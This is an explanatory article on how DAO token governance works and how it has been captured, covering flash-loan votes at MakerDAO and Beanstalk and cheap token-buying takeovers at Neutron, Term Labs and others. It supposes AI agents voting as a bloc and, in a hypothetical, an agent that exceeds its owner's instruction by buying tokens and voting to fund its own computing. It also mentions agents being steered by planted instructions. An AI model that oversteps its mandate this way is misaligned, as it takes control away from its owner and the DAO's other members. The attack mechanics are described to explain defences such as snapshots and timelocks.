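# Can token-based and on-chain governance keep autonomous AI agents from capturing it?

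## What is on-chain governance, and what would it mean for AI agents to capture it?

On-chain governance is a way for a group to make decisions by voting through a blockchain, with programs on that blockchain carrying out the result. Groups that work this way are called decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. Their members control money or software through votes recorded on a blockchain or tied to one. Some DAOs pay for scientific research, own art or invest in start-ups, but finance is the main field. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), a survey of democracy in DAOs, dates their breakthrough to the summer of 2020, when projects such as the lending service Compound and the exchange Uniswap released voting tokens and control passed from their founding teams to their token holders.

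An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps and can take actions such as signing transactions. An agent that can sign transactions can also vote in a DAO, though how much this matters depends on how the vote works.

### Accounts, contracts, tokens and treasuries

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. On Ethereum, where the vast majority of DAOs run, assets sit in accounts. An ordinary account has a private key, which is a secret number used to sign transactions, and a linked public key that lets everyone else check the signature. Opening such an account is free, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a guide on the Ethereum project's website. It also requires no registration or identification, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) counts among the features of cryptocurrency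 that bear directly on AI. Anyone who copies a private key gains the same power over the account as its owner. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes this authority as a bearer asset, meaning that, like a banknote, it works for whoever has it.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and carries out its rules automatically. Like other accounts, it has an address, but it has no private key, so nobody can sign on its behalf. It runs only when a transaction calls it, and nobody can edit its code after deployment. Developers who want to allow later changes must write the contract to accept new settings from one authorized address. In a DAO, that address usually belongs to another contract, which acts only on the result of a vote.

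A governance token is a tradable token whose holders can vote, usually with one vote per token. Under that rule, one person with 500 tokens has as many votes as 500 people with one token each. The treasury is the assets that the DAO's contracts hold, often including a large reserve of its own token. In December 2025, Uniswap's voters ordered the destruction of 100 million of the exchange's UNI tokens held in its treasury.

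### One proposal, from forum post to execution

That order began as a plan for discussion. Walsh and Ng (2025) announced it in *UNIfication* on 10 November 2025 for the Uniswap Foundation, which supports the exchange's community, together with Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams. On the governance forum, Adams, Ng and Walsh (2025), in *UNIfication Proposal*, asked token holders to use part of the trading fees to destroy UNI, which shrinks the supply. They also asked for a yearly budget of 20 million UNI for Uniswap Labs, the company that develops the software, and for most of the Foundation's staff to move there. Commenters asked whether cutting the fee earned by those who supply assets for trading from 0.3 to 0.25 percent would drive them to rival exchanges, and whether the new budget overlapped with the Foundation's existing one.

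Code does not enforce anything said on the forum. The April 2026 version of Uniswap's *Governance Process* requires at least seven days of discussion, followed by a five-day poll on Snapshot, a website for off-chain voting. The plan needs 10 million UNI in favor in that poll to go further. In this case, a committee then negotiated a contract between Labs and DUNI, the legal entity that Uniswap's governance had adopted, and Adams submitted the final version on-chain.

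Submitting a proposal requires 1 million UNI of voting power, and only delegates hold voting power. A delegate is a person, firm or program that casts the votes token holders have assigned to it. Holders who want to vote for themselves must name themselves as delegate. Holders keep their tokens when they delegate, so they can reassign the votes later.

The proposal has a description for people to read and a list of function calls for the contract to run. Adams, Ng and Walsh listed eight calls. Only the calls have any effect. Most voters cannot read them without help, so Uniswap's voting interfaces include a tool that simulates the calls and shows what they would change.

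A two-day waiting period follows. When it ends, the contract fixes each delegate's voting power using a balance snapshot, a record of how many tokens each holder had at an earlier block (not to be confused with the website Snapshot). The snapshot prevents double voting, according to OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a manual for ready-made voting contracts. Without it, a holder could vote, send the tokens to a second account and vote with them again. The snapshot also means that a holder who withdraws a delegation during a vote reduces the delegate's power only in later votes.

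Voting stays open for seven days. To count, a vote must reach a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part. In OpenZeppelin's standard setup, votes in favor and abstentions count towards the quorum, and most DAOs set it at 4 percent of all tokens, while Uniswap requires 40 million UNI in favor. When voting closed on 25 December, more than 125 million UNI had backed the plan and 742 UNI had opposed it, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025).

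The proposal then waited two days in a timelock, a forced delay between approval and execution that gives users who dislike the decision time to withdraw their assets. In OpenZeppelin's design, the timelock contract also holds the treasury and the control rights over the DAO's other contracts, so no decision can bypass the delay. After the two days, any account can trigger the execution without an official signing off.

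Other DAOs, such as Compound and ENS, use much the same stages with different numbers. ENS is a naming system for Ethereum, and its rules appear in *Process of submitting a Proposal*.

| | Uniswap | Compound | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting power needed to propose | 1 million UNI | 25,000 COMP | 100,000 ENS |
| Wait before voting | 2 days | 2 days | none |
| Voting period | 7 days | 3 days | 7 days |
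| Votes needed | 40 million in favor | majority, and 400,000 in favor | at least 50% approval, quorum of 1% |
| Timelock | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |

### Votes that code executes and votes that people must honor

Five of Uniswap's eight calls destroyed tokens, set money aside for the new budget or changed who controls and receives fees, all of which smart contracts could do on their own. The other three calls entered into legal agreements, one of them with Labs. Much of what voters had approved was in that agreement or outside the code altogether. Labs was to stop charging fees in its own app and wallet, and employees were to change employer. Smart contracts on Ethereum can't make those changes, which depend on managers keeping their word or a court enforcing it.

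ENS's rules distinguish executable proposals from social ones. An executable proposal is a series of operations for the DAO's accounts to perform. A social proposal asks for agreement on something that nobody can enforce on-chain, such as a petition to the people who hold the system's root keys. ENS's *Voting Period Bulletin* describes social proposals as binding only socially. Balietti and colleagues see this as a weakness of off-chain voting, since a DAO may not honor the result. The same weakness protects members against a hostile majority, because the winner of a social vote still needs the cooperation of people who can refuse, while the winner of an executable vote gets the assets without anyone else's consent.

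### Why a contract cannot check who is voting

When a vote arrives, the network checks that the signature matches the account, and the voting contract looks up how much voting power the account had at the snapshot and whether it has already voted. These checks don't cover what produced the signature, so it is equally valid whether a person clicked a button, a script ran on a timer or an AI model chose the answer. The distinction between human and machine votes is also unclear off the blockchain. If a holder approves whatever an assistant recommends, the vote is human only in form. A program that follows its owner's written instructions exactly may also express a human choice quite well.

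This gets in the way of the most obvious safeguard, a cap on the votes of AI agents. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, state the cap as a formal requirement: the voting power of AI agents should not exceed a fraction τ of the total. If *A* is the set of accounts that agents run and *w* the voting power of an account, then

Σ *w* over *A* ≤ τ · Σ *w* over all accounts.

The votes are easy to add up, but it is hard to know which accounts belong in *A*. Xia and colleagues find no current standard that guarantees the necessary proof of identity and no DAO that enforces such a cap. A proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, would set up public registries for agents, but an account missing from a registry could belong to a person or to an unregistered agent.

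### What counts as capture

Capture here means lasting control of a DAO's decisions by a party its members did not mean to put in charge. The party can be a person, a company, a program or a voting bloc, which is a set of accounts that vote alike because they share an owner, have an agreement or are designed similarly.

Capture differs from theft because it requires lasting control. In April 2022 an anonymous attacker took $182 million from Beanstalk, another DAO, through a governance attack, which uses a DAO's own voting process to take assets or control against the interest of its other members. The attacker did not stay to govern, so this was not capture. Compound's case is closer to capture. In mid-2024 a large holder known as Humpy gathered COMP in several wallets and passed a proposal that sent part of Compound's reserves to a vault under that holder's control. Many in the community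 called it an attack. One such victory is not yet capture by the definition above, but a bloc that could repeat it at will would have captured the DAO.

Control is capture, rather than ordinary influence, when the members did not intend it. Delegates who win every vote because token holders trust them have influence, which the holders can withdraw. Founders are harder to classify. A study of 872 DAOs that Balietti and colleagues cite found that in 7.54 percent of them, project insiders had on average enough votes to decide alone. If members knew this when they joined, the concentration of power is not capture.

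People can accept a voting rule without wanting every outcome it permits, so a token vote can be captured even when the buyer follows the rules. Some token holders may disagree, on the grounds that members accepted rules that let anyone buy votes, so a buyer with a majority is legitimately in charge. That position is coherent, but it would make the Compound proposal unobjectionable by definition and leave no way to describe what the members were complaining about.

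AI agents could be involved in capture in three ways, and the difference lies in who is in control.

An agent can be the tool of a human attacker, who sets the goal and collects the gain. The agent makes the attacker's work easier by watching proposals, drafting text or casting votes.

Many agents can vote alike even when each acts for a different person or organization, known as its principal. If thousands of holders use assistants built on the same model, the assistants may reach the same decision without coordinating. Xia and colleagues warn that outcomes could then reflect the preferences of a few model operators. Even if no operator tries to influence the votes, the other members face a bloc they cannot outvote. Someone who learns to manipulate the model can also move all of these votes together.

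An agent can also pursue goals that no principal gave it. Xia and colleagues point out that agents learn their strategies and may end up with goals that conflict with their operators' intentions. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but they say it is still an open research question which of these threats are realistic. If an agent does pursue its own goals, the other members may have no person to persuade, sue or pay off.

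### A DAO with 1,000 tokens

A hypothetical DAO has 1,000 tokens, each carrying one vote, and holders usually cast 100 votes on a proposal. A proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and at least 40 votes are cast.

Suppose a newcomer buys 101 tokens from holders who never vote. Even if the regular voters cast all 100 of their tokens against a proposal, the newcomer wins by 101 to 100 with about a tenth of the supply. Buying from the regular voters would take only 51 tokens, because each purchase adds a vote to one side and removes one from the other. If the newcomer empties the treasury and sells the tokens, the members have suffered a theft but still have their DAO. If the newcomer stays and keeps winning votes, that is capture. The capture is fragile at first, because one more no vote from a previously inactive token would tie the vote and defeat the proposal. The newcomer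 can make its control more secure by changing the rules. In Compound's system, for example, a vote can change the number of tokens needed to make a proposal. Raising that threshold to 101 tokens here would prevent the regular voters from making proposals even if they pooled all their tokens.

A delegate to whom regular voters have assigned 60 of their 100 tokens also wins every vote, but the holders chose the delegate and can take their votes back before the next proposal.

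If the newcomer leaves the voting to an AI agent, the count does not change and the newcomer is still the captor. In a second case, there is no newcomer, but 150 silent holders with one token each turn on assistants built on the same model. Turnout rises from 100 tokens to 250. If the assistants all vote the same way, they beat the regular voters even when those voters are unanimous. They still win, by 126 to 124, if 24 of them side with the regular voters. If the assistants split 75 to 75 because their owners want different things, the regular voters decide the outcome as before.

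Finally, an agent starts with 20 tokens and an instruction to vote as its owner would. It trades, buys 81 more and backs proposals that pay for its own computing costs, which nobody asked it to do. The result is again 101 to 100, and the public record of the vote looks the same as when a person bought the tokens.

### A cure for low turnout, or a new concentration of power

The hopeful view is that agents could raise voter turnout, which averages 6.3 percent by one estimate that Balietti and colleagues cite. Reading proposals is tedious, and a small holder's vote rarely decides anything. An agent could watch every DAO its owner has a stake in and alert the owner when something matters, or vote according to the owner's stated preferences, even on weekends and holidays. Higher turnout would also make it more expensive to buy enough tokens to force a hostile proposal through. In the invented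 DAO, a buyer facing 300 independent votes against a proposal would need 301 tokens from silent holders, up from 101.

The worry is that AI agents would add many votes without adding more independent judgment. Xia and colleagues expect that a single capable agent could collect delegations from many users, adding to the concentration of voting power already visible among human voters. Balietti and colleagues also worry that owners who trust their agent may stop following events and never tell it that their views have changed, and that outsiders may trick it with planted instructions. *DAO-AI* (2025) raises the added difficulty that an AI system voting on behalf of a whole DAO serves many stakeholders who want different things.

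The 150 assistants in the invented DAO fit both accounts. They more than double turnout, but if they all reason the same way, they also give one model control of every decision. The hopeful view holds only to the extent that an assistant's vote changes when its owner's wishes change, and the blockchain does not record those wishes.

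## How did flash loans let attackers win a vote with borrowed tokens?

The newcomer in the hypothetical DAO had to buy 101 tokens to outvote the regular voters, and would lose money if the token price fell. A flash loan can remove that expense and risk. It is an unsecured loan that the borrower takes and repays within one blockchain transaction. If the borrowed tokens carry votes, the borrower has those votes until the transaction ends. Whether that is long enough to win depends on when the DAO counts votes and how soon it acts on the result.

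### Why the lender needs no collateral

An ordinary lender asks for collateral because the borrower may not repay. Flash lenders rely instead on the atomicity of blockchain transactions: either every step in a transaction takes effect or none does. Within one transaction, the borrower's contract requests tokens, the lender's contract sends them, and the borrower's contract uses and returns them, sometimes with a fee (Mandin, 2025, *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, a Bank of Canada staff paper). If the repayment fails, the network cancels every step, including the payout. A borrower who doesn't repay therefore never received the loan (Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei, 2023, *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*, on a blog for Bank of England staff).

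The lender doesn't need to check who the borrower is or whether the borrower has any money. The borrower also risks little, since a failed attempt costs only the network's processing fee. The lending service Aave made the first flash loan, worth $33.10, in January 2020. Mandin counted more than $2 trillion in flash loans on Ethereum and compatible blockchains in 2024. Most borrowers use them to profit from price differences between markets, according to Saggers and colleagues.

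A pool that holds governance tokens can lend them, and a voting contract that counts current balances gives a borrower the same votes as an owner. Suppose the hypothetical DAO counted votes that way and executed a proposal as soon as it had enough support. The newcomer could borrow 101 tokens, outvote the 100 regular votes, take the treasury and return the tokens, all in one transaction. Aave charged a fee of 0.09 percent in early 2020, so at that rate the loan would cost less than a tenth of a token.

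That fee appears in *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020), which warned in February that an attacker could use a flash loan to take over MakerDAO, one of the largest DAOs in finance. A month later, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2020) also named governance as the likely next target of flash loans.

### MakerDAO, October 2020

MakerDAO runs the system behind Dai, a token that tracks the US dollar. Holders of its governance token, MKR, vote by locking their tokens behind a proposal, and a new proposal passes once it has more MKR behind it than the last winner. On 26 October 2020 the start-up B.Protocol used a flash loan to obtain 13,000 MKR, worth about $7 million. It voted for a proposal that included giving it access to Maker's price feeds, and the proposal passed.

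B.Protocol's chief executive, Yaron Velner, told CoinDesk that the company had been waiting extra days for this access. He thought the vote would probably have ended the same way without the loan. In the MakerDAO forum thread *[Urgent] Flash Loans and securing the Maker Protocol*, he wrote "We meant no harm" but regretted that his team had not disclosed the weakness more responsibly.

MakerDAO's *Episode 116* (2020), the minutes of a governance call, records that on 27 October, a day after the vote, the MKR available for flash loans exceeded the amount behind the winning proposal for the first time. For a short while, anyone could have passed a hostile proposal without owning any MKR. The proposal would have taken effect only after 12 hours, but the team considered that a short time to gather enough holders to stop it.

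MKR holders responded by extending the delay to 72 hours, which would give them the weekend and one more day to deal with a proposal passed on a Friday. They also removed two emergency powers that bypassed the delay, one to freeze price feeds and the other to halt liquidations, the forced sales of borrowers' collateral. This made Maker more vulnerable to an attack using false prices, because a false price took effect after one hour and a freeze would now come three days later, too late to stop it.

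In December, MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020) asked holders to approve a voting contract that would release tokens only in a later block than the one in which they were locked. This would prevent a voter from borrowing, voting and repaying within one transaction, so the emergency powers could safely be restored.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

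Beanstalk issued Bean, a token with a target price of one dollar. Users who deposited certain assets received voting power in return. Beanstalk normally closed voting before a proposal could take effect, so late deposits didn't count. An emergency rule let anyone execute a proposal sooner if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

*Perils of current DAO governance* (Manzano Kharman and Smyth, 2024) reports that the attack took 13 seconds, counting only the execution. Other accounts give times of up to a day, which includes the wait after the filing.

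The attacker deposited enough Beans to qualify as a proposer and submitted two proposals on 16 April, according to *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, an analysis by Stephens, the head of the security firm Veridise. One would donate $250,000 to a Ukraine relief address. The other would hand over Beanstalk's assets, but it pointed to an address that did not yet contain any code, so voters could not read what they were authorizing.

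On 17 April, after the 24 hours had passed, the attacker used a single transaction to borrow more than $1 billion, convert it into deposits that carried votes, reach about 79 percent of the voting power, execute the hostile proposal and repay the loans. Because Beanstalk gave votes for deposits, the attacker could borrow widely available dollar-pegged tokens and did not need to find a large supply of a governance token. Two of the loans, for $500 million and $350 million, are among the five largest that Saggers and colleagues found on Aave.

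The waiting period gave little protection because it began when the proposal was filed, not when it won a majority. During those 24 hours, members could see two odd proposals but no hostile majority. The developers later said they had found the situation "very strange" but had not realized an attack was in progress, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. A timelock after the vote would have given them time to react once the majority was visible.

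Most accounts put the loss at about $182 million, but the attacker kept much less. Blockworks estimates the profit at $75 million, Halborn, another security firm, at $76 million, and Stephens at about $80 million. The development team's statement, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), reports about $77 million in stolen user assets other than Beanstalk's own. Stephens attributes the difference between the loss and the profit to loan repayments, trading fees and the poor prices the attacker got when cashing out. Blockworks reports that Bean lost 90 percent of its value immediately after the attack, so the attack destroyed part of the $182 million rather than transferring it.

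Beanstalk's team shut off governance and paused the system. Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that the team also offered the attacker a bounty for returning 90 percent of the money. Omniscia, which had audited Beanstalk, said that the exploited code differed from the code it had checked, but the developers disputed this. In a summary that The Paypers quotes, the project's leaders acknowledged the underlying mistake, writing that Beanstalk lacked a "flash loan resistant measure" of the share of votes in favor.

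### Counting votes from an earlier block

A balance snapshot provides such a measure. Let *b(a, n)* be the number of tokens in account *a* at the end of block *n*. If voting takes place in block *t*, the contract sets the account's voting power at

*w(a)* = *b(a, s)*, where *s* < *t*.

A flash loan is taken out and repaid within one transaction, and therefore within one block. The borrowed tokens have left the account by the end of that block, so they never appear in *b*. Borrowing during the vote is too late to change *w*, and a flash loan in block *s* doesn't increase it either. Uniswap's procedure works this way.

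The snapshot must come from a block that has already ended. FutureSwap, a trading platform, had a contract that took each snapshot in the same transaction that created the proposal, when borrowed tokens could still be in the account. On 14 December 2025, an attacker used a flash loan to win a vote there. Verichains' *Governance Attack* estimates the loss at about $500,000, while Crypto News Navigator puts it at $830,000 or more. Verichains recommends using a snapshot from a previous block and adding a delay between the proposal and the vote.

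The word "snapshot" can be confusing here. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes Beanstalk's voting as snapshot-based, but also says that newly acquired tokens gained voting power immediately. According to Stephens, the emergency rule counted deposits at the moment of execution, which a snapshot from an earlier block would have prevented.

Even a correct snapshot records only how many tokens an account held at one moment. Someone who borrows tokens through an ordinary loan the day before and returns them the day after can still vote with all of them, despite no longer having a stake in the outcome. So can someone who buys tokens before the snapshot and sells them afterwards. Both methods cost more than a flash loan, because the borrower usually has to provide collateral and pay interest, while the buyer has to pay the full price upfront and bears any fall in value.

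Christopher Mooney of MakerDAO's smart-contract team warned on the October call that ordinary MKR loans would still be a risk after the flash-loan fix. Another participant suggested making newly deposited tokens wait a month before they could vote, which would force an attacker to keep paying for the loan. When a similar idea came up on the forum, a contributor working on the fix replied that longer locks might also deter honest voters, who would be unable to sell their tokens in the meantime.

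*Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes time-weighted snapshots, which account for how long a voter has held tokens. For example, if voting power were a simple average of ten daily snapshots, 101 tokens held for only one of those days would count as about ten votes. Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the security firm Sigma Prime, also recommends basing voting power on more than one block.

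Neither method restrains a long-standing large holder. Stephens writes that the flash loan made the Beanstalk attack cheap, but that anyone with enough deposits could have done the same without one. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, finds that many DAOs with delegated voting already have holders large enough to take control.

### How common such takeovers have been

Flash-loan takeovers are rare, but one was very expensive. A study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger counted 72 flash-loan attacks of all kinds between February 2020 and July 2024, with total losses of $1.211 billion. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds*, reports that the costliest categories included a single governance attack, which took $181 million, about 15 percent of all the losses. The MakerDAO vote fell within the same period, but nobody lost money in it.

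The FutureSwap attack came after the study ended and was far smaller. It also hit a project that appeared unattended, since the last post on its X account was from 2022, according to Crypto News Navigator (2026).

*Governance Exploits in Disguise*, an article on a personal website, argues that these attacks stayed rare because Beanstalk's losses persuaded other projects to add defenses. The dates only partly support this, since the article says that Compound, Aave and Uniswap had added protection by 2021 or 2022, and Beanstalk was attacked in April 2022. More likely, some of the largest targets were already protected and Beanstalk's emergency rule was an exception.

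Attackers who cannot use flash loans can still buy voting tokens. According to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026), BonkDAO lost about $21.2 million in July 2026 to someone who had spent roughly $4.4 million on tokens and used no flash loan.

### What AI adds

AI would not have made the Beanstalk attack much faster. The attacker wrote the steps in advance and the network ran them in one transaction, so neither a person nor a model had to decide anything between the loan and the repayment. Speed would not help an agent get around a proper snapshot either, because the snapshot counts only tokens held at an earlier block.

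The harder part was finding a flawed rule and preparing a proposal that would survive a day of public view. The published accounts of MakerDAO, Beanstalk and FutureSwap do not attribute this work to AI, but AI could make flaws easier to find. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) records a $4.7 million theft in which attackers reportedly used AI tools to exploit weaknesses in aging blockchain code. They targeted a bridge, which moves assets between blockchains, rather than a vote, and the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of a news report. If such tools work equally well on voting contracts, neglected projects like FutureSwap are most at risk, because old flaws may remain in their code and nobody may be watching for new proposals.

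Defenders could use the same tools. At Beanstalk, a program that checked every new proposal could have warned members that one proposal pointed to an address without code. Stephens argues that an automated test of the live contracts during the 24-hour wait would have exposed the attack and might have stopped it, though his firm sells a tool for this. The developers already knew something was odd, so a warning would have helped only if it had identified the problem in time for them to shut off governance.

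## Why is control of a DAO often cheap to buy?

Control of a DAO can be cheap because a buyer has to outvote only the people who vote. The price of a governance token may also have little to do with the value of the assets its holders can move. BonkDAO's attacker paid about $4.4 million for voting tokens and took $21.2 million. Two months later, an attacker on the blockchain Neutron spent about $20,200 on tokens and gained control of more than $9 million.

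### How few voters decide

Compound and Uniswap record their votes on Ethereum, where anyone can count them. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) covers 133 Compound proposals and 3,335 voters from March 2020 to November 2022.

At the end of that period there were 10 million COMP tokens, with 2.7 million held by Compound's own contracts and 7.3 million in circulation. Only delegated tokens carried votes, and holders had delegated just 2.7 million. On an average proposal, about a third of the delegated tokens voted, or about 900,000. That is 12 percent of the tokens in circulation and 9 percent of all COMP, so turnout figures for DAOs mean little unless they state which total they refer to.

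Most of those votes came from a few accounts. An average proposal attracted 71 voters, but the three or so largest voters (2.84 on average) cast half the votes. Among 99 proposals that Compound executed, an average of 3.25 voters were enough to reach the quorum and win, and two were enough for half of the proposals. Ten voters held 57.86 percent of Compound's delegated COMP, and ten held 44.72 percent of Uniswap's delegated UNI. Three investment firms, Polychain Capital, Bain Capital Ventures and a16z, together had a third of Compound's delegated votes. The true concentration may be higher, because one owner can use several accounts, and Messias and colleagues could identify the owners of only 3.42 percent of the voting accounts.

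They also found that Compound's three most active voters tended to support the same proposals, and they describe such groups as potential coalitions. This is weak evidence of coordination, because half of Compound's proposals received at least 99.99 percent of votes in favor, so any two regular voters would agree most of the time.

Other research suggests that Compound is not unusual. In *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024) found that DAOs have lower participation and more concentrated voting power than traditional companies. Large voters, whom they call blockvoters, control 76.2 percent of the voting power in DAO decisions.

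Small holders have good reason not to vote, since each on-chain vote costs a network fee. At Compound, the fee averaged $7.88 and once reached $294.02. That is negligible for a fund with 300,000 tokens, but the median voter paid $6.69 per token of voting power. More than half of the voters voted only once.

Some rules also concentrate voting power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined 48 DAOs on Ethereum and found that token registration, staking and delegation all contribute to the concentration, although DAOs introduced these mechanisms to improve security or participation. Compound, for example, counts only tokens whose holders have named a delegate, which excludes more than half of the circulating tokens from every vote.

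Concentrated voting power can be an obstacle to someone who wants to buy control. Three funds with 900,000 votes between them can defeat most newcomers if the funds are paying attention. But if they sell their tokens or lose interest, a buyer may have hardly anyone left to outvote.

### From low turnout to a low price

Suppose the hypothetical DAO's 1,000 tokens cost $10 each, or $10,000 in total, and the vote controls $50,000 of assets. The regular voters cast 100 votes, so a newcomer can outvote them by buying 101 tokens from holders who don't vote. This costs $1,010, or about $1 for every $50 of assets controlled.

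If every other holder voted against the newcomer, the newcomer would need 501 tokens instead of 101, at a cost of $5,010. Low turnout reduces the cost of control to about a fifth in this example. Even with full turnout, control would cost only a tenth as much as the assets it gives access to, because all the tokens together are worth less than those assets.

In general, if *p* is the price of a token, *V* the number of votes against and *Q* the number of votes in favor that the rules require, control costs roughly

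*p* × the larger of (*V* + 1) and *Q*.

An attack can pay off whenever this cost is less than *A*, the value of the assets the winner can take. The formula is approximate because a large purchase pushes up the token price, while reselling the tokens afterwards recovers some of the money.

A higher quorum makes control more expensive, but it can also stop honest members from passing proposals. If the hypothetical DAO required 300 votes in favor, the newcomer would have to spend $3,000, but the regular voters with their 100 tokens could no longer pass anything. A quorum set as a number of tokens also becomes cheaper to meet when the token's price falls. Compound requires 400,000 votes in favor, which cost about $19 million at the token's price of roughly $48 in July 2024. At $5 a token, the same quorum would cost $2 million.

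This gap between the price of the tokens and the value of the assets can persist because a governance token usually carries a vote but no right to a share of the assets. Someone with one token in the example cannot exchange it for $50. By contrast, if a company's shares cost less in total than the cash it holds, investors can buy the company and pay out the cash, and their buying raises the share price.

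The assets often don't belong to the token holders. Users of a lending service, for example, deposit savings and collateral in contracts whose settings the token holders control. The token's price need not follow the value of those deposits. When a project declines, the token may lose nearly all its value and most voters may leave, while deposits worth millions remain in the contracts. In the formula, *p* and *V* fall but *A* does not.

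### Neutron, September 2026

Neutron, part of the Cosmos family of linked blockchains, had entered long-term maintenance in June 2026, but applications on it still held users' money. Its token holders could vote to change the administrators of two of these applications, Astroport and Drop. According to *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (Antipov, 2026), this power could override the applications' own multisignature protection, which required several people to approve a change.

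The attacker's proposal, titled "AI Agent Takeover", looked like an experiment with AI and blockchain governance, but it contained commands that would change the applications' administrators. About 11 minutes before the vote closed, the attacker bought 31.62 million of Neutron's NTRN tokens for $20,199 and immediately staked them to get voting power. The proposal passed, and the attacker began emptying ten contracts. The active phase of the attack lasted about 24 minutes.

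Antipov cites an estimate by GoPlus Security that all the staked NTRN protecting the vote was worth about $113,000, while the assets within an attacker's reach were worth about $9.4 million. Higher turnout would not have made Neutron safe, because even an attacker who had to match the entire stake would have paid little more than 1 percent of what the assets were worth.

Two ordinary safeguards would have helped more. A balance snapshot from before the vote would have excluded tokens bought in the last minutes, and a timelock would have given people time to react to the result. The attacker used an expedited proposal, which made Neutron's procedure unusually fast, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026).

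Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports that the proposal exposed $4.9 million at Astroport and $4.4 million at Drop. Neutron's operators paused that blockchain, which trapped an estimated $5 million there. The attacker had already moved some of the assets to Cosmos Hub, a separate blockchain, so its validators, the operators who add new blocks, halted that chain too, for 24 hours and 48 minutes.

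During the halt, the validators arranged to move the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's own token, to an account controlled by several companies that run validators. Antipov and Whale Alert put the amount at about 1.23 million ATOM, but White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* gives 1.73 million. The attacker kept about $1.8 million that had reached Ethereum before the halt.

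The halt of Cosmos Hub secured ATOM worth a little over $2.2 million, according to Toon, less than half of what the pause of Neutron had trapped. Nobody had exploited Cosmos Hub itself, but all its users, including people who had nothing to do with Neutron, had to wait a day because of a vote on another chain. The rescue also depended on validators agreeing within hours to override the normal rules. They could not have secured the funds if the attacker had moved everything to Ethereum at once.

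### Term Labs, Hifi Finance and Moonwell

A month before Neutron, an attacker bought enough governance tokens to control votes over the vaults of Term Labs, a lending project, and took about $8.5 million from them. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) puts the cost of the tokens at about $951. That page is an automated summary of a Crypto News article, so the figure is second-hand. Even if the tokens had cost a hundred times as much, the attacker would have paid only about 1 percent of the proceeds.

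The contracts worked as written, and the attacker needed no software bug. Term Labs then closed its vaults to new deposits and revoked the governance roles, but existing users could still withdraw. Someone at the project evidently had the authority to override the token holders, but used it only after the money was gone.

In October 2026 a vote gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance, another lending project. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on the blockchain researcher Spreek, who traced the last-minute votes to four transfers funded through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. The attacker created 25 million new governance tokens, which made it much harder for the original holders to win back control in a later vote. The attacker then moved about $1 million of users' collateral. Spreek's account doesn't include the cost of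 the attack.

Late votes are effective because holders who haven't voted learn about them too late to respond. If the hypothetical DAO's newcomer had cast its 101 votes on the first day instead of minutes before the end, one more vote from a silent holder would have been enough to tie the result.

In March 2026 an attacker spent $1,808 to submit a proposal at Moonwell, a lending service on several blockchains, that would have handed over seven of its lending markets and its core contract, according to BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control*. The security firm Blockful noticed the proposal while voting was open and estimated that it could enable the theft of more than $1 million. With one day left, 68 percent of the votes were against it. Blockful still warned that the attacker could have more tokens in unknown accounts and urged the holders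 of Moonwell's emergency powers to step in. The $1,808 paid only for making the proposal, so it is not comparable with the sums that bought a majority elsewhere.

### Build Finance and Tornado Cash

The same kinds of takeover happened years before these cases. In February 2022 an attacker gathered enough tokens to win a vote at Build Finance, a small DAO that funded crypto projects. Members had blocked a first attempt, but too few opposed the second. The attacker gained control of the token contract, created more than a million new tokens and sold them to trading pools, causing a loss of about $470,000. Members still had their tokens, but these no longer gave them any say over the project.

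Tornado Cash is a DAO as well as a service, and its members lost control of it in May 2023 without anyone buying a majority. They approved a proposal that its author described as similar to an earlier one, but the code did something different and gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 legitimate ones. The attacker withdrew and sold some of the tokens members had locked up for voting, but then proposed undoing the change, and control returned to the members.

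The voters at Tornado Cash relied on the proposal's description, and this was a bigger weakness than low turnout. More voters would have made no difference if they had relied on it too. A higher token price could not have protected them either, but an independent check of the code could have.

The table compares the takeovers. For Compound, the cost is the market value of all the tokens used to vote in favor, which the voters kept.

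| | Cost of control | Assets exposed | Loss | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build Finance, February 2022 | not known | treasury and token contract | about $470,000 | limits on creating new tokens |
| Tornado Cash, May 2023 | members supplied the votes | control of the DAO | some locked tokens | independent check of the code |
| Compound, July 2024 | votes worth about $33 million | about $24 million | none | a veto over payments to the proposer |
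| Term Labs, August 2026 | about $951 (second-hand) | at least $8.5 million | about $8.5 million | limits on votes over user deposits |
| Neutron, September 2026 | $20,199 | about $9.4 million | about $1.8 million | early snapshot and timelock |
| Hifi Finance, October 2026 | not known | at least $1 million | about $1 million | time to answer late votes |

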